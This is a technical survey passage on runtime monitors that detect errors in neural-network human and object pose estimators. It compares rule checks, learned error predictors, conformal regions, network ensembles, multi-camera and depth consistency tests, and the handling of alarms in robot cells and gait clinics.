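Gupta and Carlone (2020), in *Online Monitoring for Neural Network Based Monocular Pedestrian Pose Estimation*, compared five monitors on people. The estimator was GraphCMR, then a leading network, which outputs an SMPL body surface for the person in an image. Each monitor gives that surface a score:

- FeatureM projects the surface into the image as a silhouette, finds distinctive points along its edges and counts how many match points along edges in the photograph.
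- CannyM measures how much of the silhouette's outline coincides with edges in the photograph.
- TimeM ignores the image and tests whether the body keeps its shape and moves only a little between frames.
- MRcnnM compares the silhouette with the output of Mask R-CNN, a separate network that marks which pixels belong to a person.
- ATOM is a network that Gupta and Carlone trained to predict GraphCMR's error from the image, the silhouette, the 3D joints and the estimated camera settings.

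TimeM is the closest of these to the rules in a pose monitor. Its score is:

$$\lVert \beta_t - \beta_{\text{avg}} \rVert^2 \;+\; \min_{1 \le i \le h} \,(J_{t-i} - J_t)^{\mathsf T}\, W \,(J_{t-i} - J_t)$$

$\beta_t$ holds the body's shape parameters in the current frame, $\beta_{\text{avg}}$ is their average for that person so far, and *J* holds the joint positions. The weights in *W* let hands and feet move farther than joints near the trunk. TimeM uses the smallest distance to any of the last *h* poses, so that one bad pose doesn't give the good poses after it a high score. When a person first appears, TimeM has no earlier frames to compare against and gives a score of zero.

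Gupta and Carlone correlated each score with the true error, then discarded the worst-scoring 20 per cent of poses. The table's joint-error columns come from Human3.6M. The PedX column comes from street recordings of pedestrians, where accuracy was measured by how well the silhouette overlapped the person.

| Monitor | Correlation with joint error | Fall in mean joint error | Fall in largest joint error | Correlation with overlap, PedX | Time per image |
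|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureM | 0.17 | 2.5% | 0% | 0.16 | 12 ms |
| CannyM | 0.19 | 2.4% | 0% | 0.20 | 430 ms |
| TimeM | 0.19 | 3.7% | 0% | 0.09 | 1.5 ms |
| MRcnnM | 0.28 | 4.9% | 53.4% | 0.80 | 1,250 ms |
| ATOM | 0.67 | 11.1% | 70.0% | 0.75 | 8.6 ms |

Squaring the correlations shows that TimeM accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation and ATOM for about 45 per cent. The 0 per cent for TimeM in the fourth column means that it accepted the single worst pose. That alone is little evidence against TimeM, because discarding a fifth of the poses at random would also keep the worst one four times out of five. The small fall in mean error is better evidence that TimeM was weak.

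The other two datasets consist of single photographs, so TimeM could not run on them. On LSP's sports photographs, ATOM's correlation with silhouette overlap was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for MRcnnM. On UP-3D, where the errors are those in the body surface, the correlations were only 0.46 for ATOM and 0.29 for MRcnnM.

MRcnnM uses the image, but that was not enough to predict joint error. Its score followed silhouette accuracy closely on PedX, but its correlation with joint error on Human3.6M was only 0.28. A silhouette does not show depth, and an arm held in front of the chest may not change the outline.

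This was a narrow test of rules, because TimeM has no joint limits and its soft score ranks every pose, including good ones. Length, symmetry and angle rules might also have caught more errors in a network without a body model such as SMPL.

ATOM also had an advantage because Gupta and Carlone trained it on the first half of the estimator's test data, used the next tenth for validation and tested it on the rest. It could therefore learn which scenes and poses GraphCMR handled badly in those datasets, and one of their experiments suggests that it did. A version without the silhouette still had a correlation of 0.56 with joint error on Human3.6M, but its correlation with overlap was −0.03 on PedX, which was not used in training.

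The full version of ATOM performed much better on PedX, partly because its training included extra examples with known errors, made by randomly changing the shape and pose of many estimated bodies. Without these examples, the correlation on PedX fell from 0.75 to 0.46. MRcnnM had a slightly higher correlation there, but discarding the fifth of estimates that ATOM scored worst raised the lowest overlap by 126.5 per cent, while discarding MRcnnM's worst-scored fifth left it unchanged. PedX was scored only on silhouettes, so the study does not show how well ATOM predicts joint errors on unfamiliar recordings.

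### Learned weights on geometric checks

In Chan's tests on rigid objects, geometric checks did much better than two methods based on the network's confidence. The geometric method, described earlier, combines distances between keypoints, reprojection gaps and confidence scores in a logistic regression.

The simpler one raises an alarm when the least certain keypoint falls below a confidence limit. The other uses conformal keypoint sets, which come from *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (2023). A conformal set is a region of the image that contains the true keypoint with a chosen probability 1 − *ε*. The procedure is:

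1. Run the network on *n* calibration images with known keypoints.
2. For each image, calculate a score for how strongly the prediction disagrees with the true position.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at place ⌈(1 − *ε*)(*n* + 1)⌉. With 999 images and *ε* = 0.1, this is the 900th smallest.
4. For a new image, include every position whose score would be no higher than that.

The guarantee holds only if the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, which roughly means that it could have come from the same pool. To turn the regions into a failure detector, Chan drew 50 sets of keypoints from them, calculated a pose from each set and measured how much these poses differed from the original estimate. A logistic regression then converted the differences into a probability of failure.

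| Method | AUROC, errors above 5° | AUROC, errors above 10° | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the lowest confidence | 0.663 | 0.796 | 330 ms |
| Conformal keypoint sets | 0.712 | 0.819 | 2,030 ms |
| Geometric features and confidences | 0.830 | 0.905 | 374 ms |

The averages do not show the differences between objects. At the 5-degree limit, the AUROC for a toy duck was 0.841 with the geometric method and 0.541 with conformal sets, which is little better than guessing. For a drill, conformal sets scored slightly higher, at 0.873 compared with 0.859 for the geometric method.

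Much of the gain came from the learned weights rather than from geometry. When Chan gave the logistic regression only the confidence scores, the AUROC at 5 degrees was 0.798, compared with 0.663 for a limit on the lowest score. Adding both geometric features raised it by 0.032. Keypoint distances alone and reprojection gaps alone each reached about 0.785, so the three kinds of feature seem to carry much of the same information. Chan also rendered the object in its estimated pose and compared the rendering with the photograph, which raised the time to 1,220 milliseconds per image without improving the AUROC at 5 degrees.

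The regression needs more labelled examples when errors are rarer. Chan trained on a fifth of the 1,214 images, tested on the rest and repeated this for each fifth. Training on only a tenth of the images made little difference at the 5-degree limit, but about half of the estimates were wrong by that measure, so even a small sample contained many failures. If only 1 per cent of poses were wrong, collecting as many failures as a fifth of Chan's data contained, roughly 940, would take about 94,000 labelled poses. All the images also came from one collection of eight objects, so the test does not cover changes of camera or room.

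### Four corners of a runway

A geometric check can also use a threshold derived from statistics. Satellite navigation receivers use signals from more satellites than they need and test whether all the signals are consistent with one position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts this test, called residual-based integrity monitoring, to a camera on a landing aircraft.

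A network locates the four corners of the runway in the image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. Since the runway's dimensions are known, the program can calculate the aircraft position and rotation that fit the corners best. It then projects the real corners back into the image and adds up the squared gaps, or residuals, each divided by its predicted variance:

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left( \frac{(x_k - \hat{x}_k)^2}{\sigma_{x,k}^2} + \frac{(y_k - \hat{y}_k)^2}{\sigma_{y,k}^2} \right)$$

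Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's pose has six unknown numbers, so two coordinates are redundant. If the network's errors follow the predicted distributions, *T* follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, which determines the limit on *T*. For a rate of 1 per cent, the limit is 9.21, as in the Kalman filter test for a 2D position. With standard deviations of 1 pixel, gaps of half a pixel in all eight coordinates give *T* = 2, which passes, while gaps of 2 pixels give *T* = 32 and raise an alarm.

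In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft pose fits such corners, so the residuals were large. When Valentin and colleagues introduced the same error into all their validation images, the values of *T* were clearly separate from the normal ones. They tested only this kind and size of error.

The false-alarm rate is correct only if the predicted standard deviations are correct. Valentin and colleagues found theirs slightly too small and suggested enlarging them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. If every standard deviation needs that 20 per cent increase, *T* is 1.44 times too large, and a limit meant to give 1 per cent false alarms gives about 4 per cent.

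The test also misses errors that are consistent with one another. If the network located all four corners of a parallel runway of the same size, those corners would fit a wrong aircraft position perfectly. Rule checks on human poses likewise miss a pose that is wrong but plausible.

A similar test could work for a person whose bone lengths are already known. For a 17-joint skeleton, the monitor could divide the squared length error of each of the 16 segments by its variance and add up the results. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, a limit of 32.0 would give 1 per cent false alarms. But neighbouring segments share a joint, so their errors are correlated, and the limit would need checking on real recordings.

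### Why the results differ

TimeM did poorly on people, while geometric features worked well on rigid objects. This is partly because a rigid object's keypoints must all fit one fixed shape, which makes errors easier to detect.

A monitor's performance also depends on how it weights its features. TimeM adds a difference in shape numbers to a squared distance between joints. These have different units, so whichever happens to vary more dominates the score. Chan's logistic regression learned from labelled failures how much each feature should count. Neither study gave human length errors, excess joint angles and jumps to such a regression, though doing so would test more fairly how much information the rules contain.

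The types of error also differed. Some of GraphCMR's worst outputs were normal bodies that faced the wrong way or were in the wrong place in the image. A rule that tests only the body's shape cannot detect these errors. But when the mouse network confused two paws, it often produced a posture that no mouse adopts.

A check can be useful even if its correlation with the error is low. Suppose 990 of 1,000 poses have an average error of 60 mm, with a standard deviation of 30 mm, and the other ten have errors of 150 mm. A rule that flags five of those ten and nothing else halves the gross errors with no false alarms, but its correlation with the error is only 0.20, about the same as TimeM's. TimeM was not such a rule, because it accepted the worst pose, but the example shows why a correlation and an AUROC should not be compared directly.

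### What calibrated uncertainty adds

A confidence score can rank keypoints by reliability without indicating how large their errors might be. A calibrated uncertainty estimate indicates the likely size of the error, for example with 95 per cent intervals that should contain about 95 per cent of the true values.

Pose networks rarely achieve this without extra work. In *Plausible Uncertainties for Human Pose Regression*, Bramlage, Karg and Curio (2023) tested two established methods of estimating uncertainty and found that both underestimated the errors, so they added a recalibration step. *On the Calibration of Human Pose Estimation* (2023) adds a small network to an existing estimator to predict each keypoint's accuracy. The added network has a separate output for visibility because low confidence does not reliably indicate that a joint is hidden.

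Donahue, Djuraskovic and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Trustworthy Clinical Gait Analysis*, tested calibrated uncertainty on 68 people, many of whom had neurological conditions or artificial legs. Eight to twelve cameras filmed each person. Their program fitted a skeleton with joint limits to the keypoints from all the cameras and calculated a mean and standard deviation for every joint angle at every moment. The team compared its step-length results with measurements from a walkway that records where each foot lands.

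They measured calibration with the expected calibration error. For each of *N* steps, *u* is the share of the model's predicted errors that are no larger than the actual one. If the model is calibrated, the values of *u* spread evenly between 0 and 1, so after sorting:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| u_{(i)} - \frac{i}{N} \right| \approx 0$$

The result was 0.05 for step length. More usefully for a clinic, the predicted uncertainty separated accurate measurements from inaccurate ones. The median step-length error was 16.2 mm over all steps, 12.0 mm for the more certain half and 38.7 mm for the least certain tenth. A clinic could therefore use the predicted uncertainty to discard doubtful steps without needing an instrumented walkway.

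The benefit differed between groups. Keeping the more certain half of each group's steps reduced the median error from 23.1 to 17.3 mm for neurological patients, but only from 16.1 to 15.7 mm for people with artificial legs. The error rose slightly for children, from 10.7 to 11.2 mm. The neurological patients also had the highest uncertainty, so a single limit for everyone would discard more of their steps than anyone else's.

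The calibration error was below 0.1 for most joint angles, but only after the team subtracted each participant's average difference from the marker-based system. At the hip, this difference averaged 23 degrees because the two systems define the angle differently. The intervals do not account for this offset, and a clinic without markers could not measure it. Even after the correction, only about 70 per cent of pelvis rotations lay inside their 95 per cent intervals. The method took about 50 minutes to process a session of five walks, so it can check recordings but is too slow to be a runtime monitor.

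Calibration is also hard to test without true poses. *Biomechanical Reconstruction with Confidence Intervals from Multiview Markerless Motion Capture* (2025), which introduced the method, used the keypoints with the highest confidence scores as a substitute. This test cannot reveal errors that the keypoint network makes with high confidence.

In Thumm and colleagues' robot cell, calibrated uncertainty sets the size of the space the robot must avoid. Their program forecasts the positions of 13 joints over ten frames and puts a sphere around each position. They wanted at most 1 in 10,000 true positions to lie outside the spheres. Spheres based on the network's own standard deviations left 68 in 10,000 outside. Conformal calibration, which multiplies each standard deviation by a factor chosen on recordings with known positions, reduced this to 1.6 in 10,000. The small remaining excess may arise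 because the calibration and test recordings showed different people, one in each.

Each forecast has 130 spheres, and 1.3 per cent of forecasts had at least one miss. A stricter factor that covers a whole forecast at once reduced this to 0.05 per cent. It also raised the median volume of the spheres from 0.09 to 0.41 cubic metres, so a robot that must avoid them has to stop more often.

The target of 1 in 10,000 is an average over all situations. If a worker crouches in 1 per cent of frames, the system could miss 1 per cent of the joint positions in those frames and still meet the target, provided it missed none in the other frames.

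Calibrated uncertainty can also improve a length rule. Suppose a worker's forearm is 26 cm long and the estimate is 30 cm. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the difference is four standard deviations and almost certainly an error. If the standard deviation is 5 cm, the difference is less than one standard deviation, so the estimate is consistent with the true length. The pose may still be too uncertain to use, so the monitor also needs a limit on the uncertainty. Otherwise an estimator could pass every consistency test by reporting large uncertainties.

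### Explanations, data, speed and unfamiliar images

| Method | What an alarm shows | Labelled data | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Which limb or joint broke which limit | None for training, but some to test the limits | 1.5 ms for TimeM |
| Limit on confidence | Which keypoint is doubtful | Some to choose the limit | Almost none |
| Learned monitor | A predicted error without a reason | Many poses with known errors | 8.6 ms for ATOM |
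| Learned weights on geometric checks | A probability of failure | Correct and incorrect poses from the same setting | 44 ms on rigid objects |
| Residual test | That the keypoints disagree, but not which is wrong | Enough to calibrate the uncertainties | Not reported separately |
| Conformal regions | How far the true position may be from the estimate | At least 99 examples for 99 per cent coverage, 9,999 for 99.99 per cent | 1,700 ms on rigid objects |

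The times come from different computers and estimators, so only large differences are meaningful. Conformal regions can be quick to compute. The robot system only multiplies a standard deviation by a stored factor, whereas most of the extra time in Chan's test went on processing full heatmaps and calculating 50 poses.

An alarm is easier to act on when it explains what is wrong. If a rule check reports that the left forearm is 40 per cent too long, a technician knows where to look, and a coaching app can ignore the left arm and continue with the right. ATOM's predicted error applies to the whole body, so the system can only accept or reject the whole pose.

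Unfamiliar images can cause every method that learns from data to fail along with the estimator. A network's confidence may stay high, a conformal guarantee no longer applies, and learned weights may no longer fit. For this reason, Thumm and colleagues run a separate monitor for unusual images, and Valentin and colleagues do not rely on predicted uncertainty alone. A forearm limit stays valid in fog or under new lighting, as long as it fits the person's body. The number of errors it catches can still change, because poor images may produce more or fewer plausible errors.

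A system can use both kinds of check, because a learned monitor can catch some plausible errors that no rule detects, and the rules can expose some of the learned monitor's failures. For example, if ATOM rated a pose as accurate although one shin had doubled in length, the length rule would flag the pose without any labelled data from the new setting.

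## Independent evidence: second networks, body-part detectors and extra views

A second check is most useful if it fails on different poses from the estimator. The two are independent if an error by the estimator makes the check no more likely to fail. For an estimator *A* and a second network *B*, this means:

$$P(B \text{ wrong} \mid A \text{ wrong}) = P(B \text{ wrong})$$

### How shared failures weaken a second opinion

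Suppose two networks, *A* and *B*, each misplace the wrist in 10 per cent of frames. Out of 1,000 frames, *A* is wrong in 100. If the errors are independent, *B* is wrong in 10 of those, so both networks fail in 1 per cent of all frames. If *B* is wrong in 50 of the 100, both fail in 5 per cent. *B* has the same accuracy in both cases, so its accuracy alone does not show how useful it is as a check on *A*.

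Adding a third network may not help much. Suppose each network fails on 10 per cent of frames, including 4 per cent where glare makes every network fail. Each network then fails on 6.25 per cent of the remaining frames. If those other failures are independent, two networks fail together on 4 + 96 × 0.0625² = 4.4 per cent of all frames, and three fail together on 4.0 per cent. Without glare, if each network still failed on 10 per cent of frames and all failures were independent, the figures would be 1 and 0.1 per cent.

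If both networks misplace the wrist, the monitor can still raise an alarm when their estimates differ. It misses the error only if they make nearly the same mistake, such as both marking the person's other wrist.

A body rule is independent of the estimator in one sense, because the length of a forearm doesn't come from the network's training images. But the rule tests only the estimator's output, so errors such as depth reflections still pass a length check. Chan's reprojection check has a similar weakness, because it calculates the object's pose from the same keypoints it then tests.

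### Schlosser's network ensemble

Running the same network twice on an image is no use as a check, because most pose networks give the same answer each time. For this reason Schlosser, in *Human Pose Estimation for Robot Safety*, a doctoral thesis from 2024, compared networks that differ in their training and usually also in their design. The method has three steps:

1. Each network processes the same image and outputs a 2D position for every keypoint.
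2. The program calculates how far apart two positions may be, given the person's size in the image.
3. For each keypoint, it compares the positions from every pair of networks. If all pairs are within the limit, it accepts the keypoint and outputs the average position. Otherwise it marks the keypoint as uncertain.

The limit imitates the scoring rule of the MPII photograph collection, which counts a keypoint as correct if its distance from the label is at most half the head size, defined as 60 per cent of the diagonal of a hand-drawn box around the head. A live image has no such box, so the program estimates the head size from the keypoints:

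$$\hat{s} = \max\left(0.6\,\ell_H,\;\; 0.6 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_S,\;\; 25 \text{ pixels}\right)$$

Here $\ell_H$ is the distance from the neck to the top of the head and $\ell_S$ is the distance between the shoulders, each averaged over the networks. The factor of one half comes from a general body model in which the shoulders are about twice as wide as the head is tall. Either length can appear close to zero when it points at the camera, but both rarely do at once, so the program takes the larger value. It ignores a length if the networks' largest measurement of it exceeds the smallest by more than 50 per cent.

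For example, a head length of 60 pixels and a shoulder width of 100 give values of 36 and 30, and the limit is half the larger value, or 18 pixels. If the person bows towards the camera and the head length shrinks to 20 pixels, the shoulder value is now larger, so the limit is 15 pixels. Overestimating the size could let errors through, but on the test images the estimated size was no larger than the annotated one in 95.4 per cent of cases and more than 50 per cent too large in only 0.24 per cent.

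Schlosser tested the method on about 3,000 people from MPII. The hourglass network repeatedly shrinks and enlarges its internal image, while HRNet processes several resolutions side by side. The table gives percentages of all annotated keypoints:

| Networks | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hourglass | 87.1 | 12.9 | 0 |
| One HRNet | 85.4 | 14.6 | 0 |
| Two hourglasses | 83.9 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
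| Two HRNets | 81.0 | 6.6 | 12.4 |
| Hourglass and HRNet | 81.7 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| Two hourglasses and HRNet | 79.1 | 4.2 | 16.7 |

Compared with a single hourglass network, the mixed pair removed 6.8 wrong keypoints in every 100 and lost 5.4 correct ones, or about 1.3 errors removed for each correct keypoint lost. Schlosser gives a ratio of 1.84, but calculates it from the hourglass's error rate and HRNet's share of correct keypoints.

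If the two networks' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.9 per cent of keypoints (12.9% × 14.6%), and on some of those they would disagree and raise an alarm. The measured 6.1 per cent is more than three times as high. Some of the excess comes from borderline cases, in which one network is just close enough to the label and the other is not. The rest comes from errors shared by the networks, which all learned from the same photographs and labels.

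Training the same design twice provided most of the benefit. Two HRNets accepted wrong positions for 6.6 per cent of keypoints, compared with 6.1 per cent for the mixed pair. The share of uncertain keypoints was almost the same. Error rates also differed widely between joints. The mixed pair's rate was 1.5 per cent for head keypoints but 8.1 per cent for wrists, which matter more when a person is beside a robot.

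Schlosser also tried to find errors with a single network's heatmaps. One method accepts a keypoint if the heatmap's peak is high enough. Another measures how much the heatmap differs from an ideal one with a single smooth bump at the chosen position. This comparison could reveal a second peak elsewhere, but it worked less well than the peak threshold.

When the peak threshold was set so that the same 81.7 per cent of keypoints were correct and accepted, 6.2 per cent were wrong but accepted for the hourglass and 8.4 per cent for HRNet. The hourglass's own confidence was therefore about as useful as adding a second network. HRNet may mostly have flagged keypoints that the hourglass had already scored low, although equal totals do not prove that the two methods caught the same errors. Unlike the peak threshold, the ensemble works with estimators that produce no heatmaps.

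### Body parts that belong to nobody

Neither comparing keypoints nor checking body rules can reveal a person whom every network missed. Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, addressed this problem with a detector for body parts. One network draws boxes around whole people, and another draws boxes around heads, torsos, hands, feet, and upper and lower arms and legs. A monitor then applies two rules:

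- If too little of a body part's box lies inside any person's box, the person detector may have missed someone.
- If a person's box contains no body part, the person may not exist.

For comparison, the team replaced the part detector with a second whole-person detector. They also tried a single network that had learned to detect both people and parts. These are the results for missed people with the detector Cascade R-CNN on 11,691 COCO photographs:

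| Source of the second opinion | Missed people found | Body parts reported where there was nobody | Share of images with a missed person that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person detector | 138 | 19 | 3% |
| Separate part detector | 1,768 | 689 | 42% |
| One network for people and parts | 2,477 | 833 | 52% |

The detectors were compared by net gain, which is the number of missed people found minus the number of false reports of body parts. The separate part detector's net gain was 1,079 and the second person detector's was 119, a factor of about 9. With another detector, YOLOX, the factor was only 2.5. Schwaiger and colleagues summarise these results as a reduction in missed people by factors of up to 9, but the number of missed people did not fall to a ninth, since 58 per cent of the images with a missed person still raised no alarm.

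The second person detector probably did badly because it had learned the same task from the same images as the first and missed many of the same people. The part detector had also learned from those images, but a hand can look normal even when furniture hides most of the person.

The single network did best even though its two kinds of output share most of their calculations. The outputs being compared need to make different errors, and using separate networks does not guarantee this. The comparison is not exact because the single network also missed different people in the first place.

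The rules can fail in crowds. If a missed worker stands directly behind a detected one, the missed worker's hand may lie inside the detected worker's box, and the monitor then assigns the hand to the wrong person. A box around an empty coat can also pass if a neighbour's arm reaches into the box. The separate part detector caught only 105 of Cascade R-CNN's 1,249 false detections, and it wrongly rejected 93 real people. With YOLOX on a second photograph collection, it rejected more real people than false detections.

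### What a second camera adds

A second camera can show depth errors that are invisible from the first. If *X* is a keypoint's estimated 3D position, $\pi_v(X)$ its projection into camera *v*, and $\hat{x}_v$ the place where the network finds the keypoint in that camera's image, the reprojection error is:

$$e_v = \lVert \hat{x}_v - \pi_v(X) \rVert$$

When the worker is filmed from the right, the wrist could be at either of two depths, 36 cm apart. A second camera in front of the worker views that gap from the side, so at a distance of 3 m and with a focal length of 900 pixels, the two positions are 900 × 0.36 / 3 = 108 pixels apart in its image. If the second camera is turned only 10 degrees from the first, the gap shrinks to about 19 pixels, which is much harder to distinguish from ordinary error. The front camera would also reveal a half-metre shift in the whole body's depth from the first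 camera, because the shift moves every keypoint in the front image by 150 pixels.

These examples assume that the 3D pose comes from the first camera alone. Many systems use both cameras to calculate it, which leaves less information for checking. Two images give four coordinates for each keypoint, and its 3D position uses three of them. Suppose two such cameras stand side by side, 50 cm apart and pointing the same way. A wrist 3 m away must appear at the same height in both images, and its sideways position differs by 900 × 0.5 / 3 = 150 pixels. If one network misplaces the wrist sideways by 30 pixels, the difference may become 120 pixels. The program then calculates a distance of 3.75 m with no reprojection error. A length rule would catch this, because the forearm would be far too long.

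*COSMIK-MPPI* (Gursoy, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) uses two webcams to track a person beside a robot arm. It calculates 3D keypoints from both images, then fits a jointed body model to those keypoints. The joint-angle error averages about 7 degrees across a range of industrial tasks.

A third camera adds two more coordinates to check for each point. *C-DOG* (2025), a method for matching points across cameras, uses the extra views to remove wrong matches that satisfy the two-camera geometry. It calculates a 3D point from each pair of views and projects it into the others.

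In *Photogrammetric 3D Model-Based Animal Behavior Classification* (November 2026), Hellwich, Heine and colleagues reported how often a third view exposes errors. They filmed a mouse opening a puzzle box from the front, side and top, and located its body parts with DeepLabCut, a widely used animal pose estimator. Their program accepts a 3D point if all three views agree and rejects it if the third contradicts the other two. If only two views have reliable detections, it accepts the point but marks it as unchecked. It also rejects points that imply impossible bone lengths or jumps.

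About a third of the keypoint detections were inconsistent with the other views. The base of the tail was a particular problem. In about 40 per cent of the frames where DeepLabCut's confidence was above 0.9 in all three views, the three detections could not belong to one 3D point. In one frame, the front view put the tail about 1,800 pixels from the mouse with a confidence of 0.95, so a confidence limit would have accepted that position. These rates measure disagreement in a single recording without known 3D positions, so they do not show how many errors the three views shared.

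With more cameras, a program can choose the 3D position that agrees with the most views. In *Mesh-Aware Epipolar Matching for Multi-View Multi-Person 3D Pose Estimation in Basketball* (2026), the program computes a candidate 3D position for a keypoint from every pair of views. It projects each candidate into all the views, counts the views where the reprojection error is below a limit, and keeps the candidate with the highest count. It then recalculates the position from the views that were counted for that candidate. This method works only if the correct views outnumber those that agree on the same wrong position.

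### What a depth sensor adds

A depth camera measures the distance to the surface at each pixel. If an estimate puts the wrist 18 cm farther away than the elbow and the sensor measures it 18 cm nearer, the pose is probably a reflection. The monitor can also detect a whole-body shift if it compares absolute distances.

Abromavičius and Maskeliūnas, in *A Lightweight Optimization Approach to the Single-Person Pose Estimation Pipeline*, a paper from 2025, used depth to correct poses. They filmed eight people with three kinds of depth camera and ran two pose networks. For connected joints *i* and *k*, their program adjusts the depths *z* until the gaps between them match the sensor's measurements *D* as closely as possible:

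$$z_k - z_i \approx D_k - D_i$$

Joints with higher confidence scores get more weight. Across the six combinations of camera and network, the variation in bone length fell from 3.0–4.7 per cent to 1.7–2.6 per cent. The correction added only 1 to 2 milliseconds per frame. The structured-light camera, which projects a pattern onto the scene, needed the largest corrections, almost 3 cm on average, because its measurements became noisier beyond 2 m.

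The researchers had no motion-capture system for comparison, so the results show that the skeletons were steadier, but not whether they were more accurate. The method also cannot detect a whole-body shift, because adding 50 cm to every estimated depth leaves the differences between them unchanged.

A monitor could use the size of the correction as a warning sign, but the depth reading is not fully independent of the estimator, because the program measures depth wherever the network places the keypoint. If the network puts the wrist on the wall behind the person, the program measures the depth of the wall. When the torso hides the hand, the program measures the torso instead, so a correct estimate may appear wrong. Even for a visible joint, the sensor measures the skin or clothing, a few centimetres in front of the joint.

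### Causes that affect several checks at once

The table shows which causes of error can affect both the estimator and a check. The second camera runs the same network, and the depth sensor sits beside the first camera.

| Cause | Second network, same image | Part detector, same image | Second camera | Depth sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare in one lens | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |
| A limb hidden from the first camera | Yes | Partly, since other parts may be visible | Often not | Yes |
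| A posture missing from the training data | Yes, if trained on similar data | Possibly | Yes | No, except through misplaced keypoints |
| Wrong camera calibration | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it misaligns the colour and depth images |

Hidden joints often produce heatmaps with several peaks. Xiong, Shi and Forssén (2026), in *MEOM*, tested how this affects 3D pose estimates of people filmed by four cameras. When they chose 3D positions by minimising reprojection error, the mean error was 38.1 mm on Human3.6M and 41.7 mm on a subset with many hidden joints and complex poses. They reduced the error on the subset to 37.7 mm by finding the position where the full heatmaps agreed, instead of first reducing each heatmap to one point. Their derivation assumes that the views are independent once the true position is known, which can fail when a workbench hides the same hand from two cameras.

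Extra viewpoints cannot remove errors that come from the training data. If the same network swaps a person's legs in every view, the swapped keypoints still triangulate to precise 3D positions, and the reprojection error is small. If it always puts the hip 5 cm too high, the views give a consistent but wrong hip position.

Image noise can affect all the networks in an ensemble. When Schlosser added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to images with pixel values from 0 to 1, a small hourglass network's share of correct keypoints fell from 83.4 to 44.8 per cent. At higher noise levels, the ensemble marked almost every keypoint as uncertain, which avoided many errors but left almost none to use. Adding noise to half the training images preserved many more correct keypoints, but the ensemble then accepted slightly more wrong ones as the noise increased. This training also worked poorly against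 slightly different noise. In one such test, the hourglass got 39.4 per cent of keypoints right, fewer than without the training.

A wrong calibration can make correct keypoints look inconsistent. In a simulation based on the mouse recording, Hellwich and colleagues found median 3D errors of about 2 mm for the head and tail base, and 4 mm for the paws. Turning the cameras 2 degrees out of alignment raised the errors to about 14 mm. A knocked camera could therefore cause false alarms on every keypoint at once.

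Designers can measure how dependent a check is on the estimator by collecting the estimator's real errors and counting how many the check accepts. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it accepts fewer than 1 in 100, they need to test it on about 300 independent errors and find that it catches them all. They also need to repeat the test separately for glare, hidden limbs and unusual postures, because a check that catches nearly all errors in good light may miss most of them in glare.

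## After an alarm: discarding, repairing or stopping the machine

After an alarm, a system can discard the pose, repair it or stop the machine. A system that discards the pose often fills the gap from nearby frames, so it needs enough good frames around the gap. Repairing the pose means changing it until it satisfies the rules, which works only if the error is small or affects a part whose position can be worked out from the rest of the pose. Stopping works only if the machine has a safe state, in which a wrong pose can do no harm.

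A robot arm can usually brake and hold its position, although it must not drop its load. A walking robot may fall over if its motors switch off. A coaching app can stop by giving no advice, and a gait clinic can ask the patient to walk again.

### How long a system can go without a pose

A program that works on a finished recording can fill a gap using the frames before and after it. Even so, Sugiyama and colleagues could fill the gaps for only 66.8 per cent of the Nagoya walkers after removing the anomalies. A study of 10,307 people can leave out the other third, which a clinic can't do because it has to assess each patient. Leaving them out may also bias the study's results towards people whose gait is easy to track.

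A live system has only the earlier frames, so it has to forecast, and a forecast can quickly go wrong. In *Seeing Through Occlusion*, Kwok, Koenig and Hu (2026) filmed one person with a depth camera during two arm movements that hid the shoulder. They filled in the missing depths with a Kalman filter that assumed constant velocity, and measured the error against marker-based motion capture. When the arm hid the left shoulder briefly, the filter's depth error was 1.9 cm, compared with 34.9 cm for the raw camera data. When the arm hid it for longer, the filter's error reached 123 cm, compared with 29 cm for the raw data. The shoulder was not moving in either test, but the filter had picked up a small false velocity and kept applying it.

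A robot cell can calculate how long it can run without an accepted pose by assuming that the worker may move towards the robot at up to 2 m/s. Suppose the robot must keep 1.2 m away, and the last accepted pose put the worker's nearest hand at 2 m. The hand could cover the spare 0.8 m in 0.4 seconds, or ten frames at 25 frames a second. If the hand was at 1.4 m, it could cover the spare 0.2 m in 0.1 seconds, which allows only two full frames.

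Schlosser's thesis proposes a similar calculation for the time between two pose results. The program adjusts the last keypoints as time passes, in line with the safety standards, so it can supply a distance on schedule even when the next pose result is late. The thesis compares this method with a laser scanner in theory but does not test it on a robot.

### Rejected frames in a 50-pose buffer

The forecasting network in the robot cell of Thumm and colleagues needs the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds. If all 50 had to come from accepted images, one rejected frame would block new forecasts for two seconds. With 5 per cent of frames rejected at random, the system would have no new forecast 92 per cent of the time. The program therefore fills the gaps with its own forecasts:

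1. If the image monitor accepts a frame, add the estimated pose to the buffer. Otherwise add the pose that the current forecast gives for this moment.
2. Forecast the next ten poses from the buffer, and run the motion monitor on the buffer.
3. Use the new forecast only if the motion monitor raises no alarm and the last three poses all came from images.
4. Otherwise keep the old forecast and move it on by one frame.

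The condition in step 3 prevents the network from forecasting indefinitely from its own forecasts. It also means that a single rejected frame blocks new forecasts for three frames, or 120 milliseconds. An old forecast gets one frame shorter at each step, so it runs out after ten steps.

Thumm and colleagues varied the number of recent poses that had to come from images:

| Poses required from images | Buffers that failed this requirement | Frames with a valid new forecast | Mean error |
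|---|---|---|---|
| Last 3 | 12.63% | 74.74% | 55.15 mm |
| Last 10 | 14.05% | 72.67% | 54.74 mm |
| All 50 | 16.57% | 68.70% | 54.14 mm |

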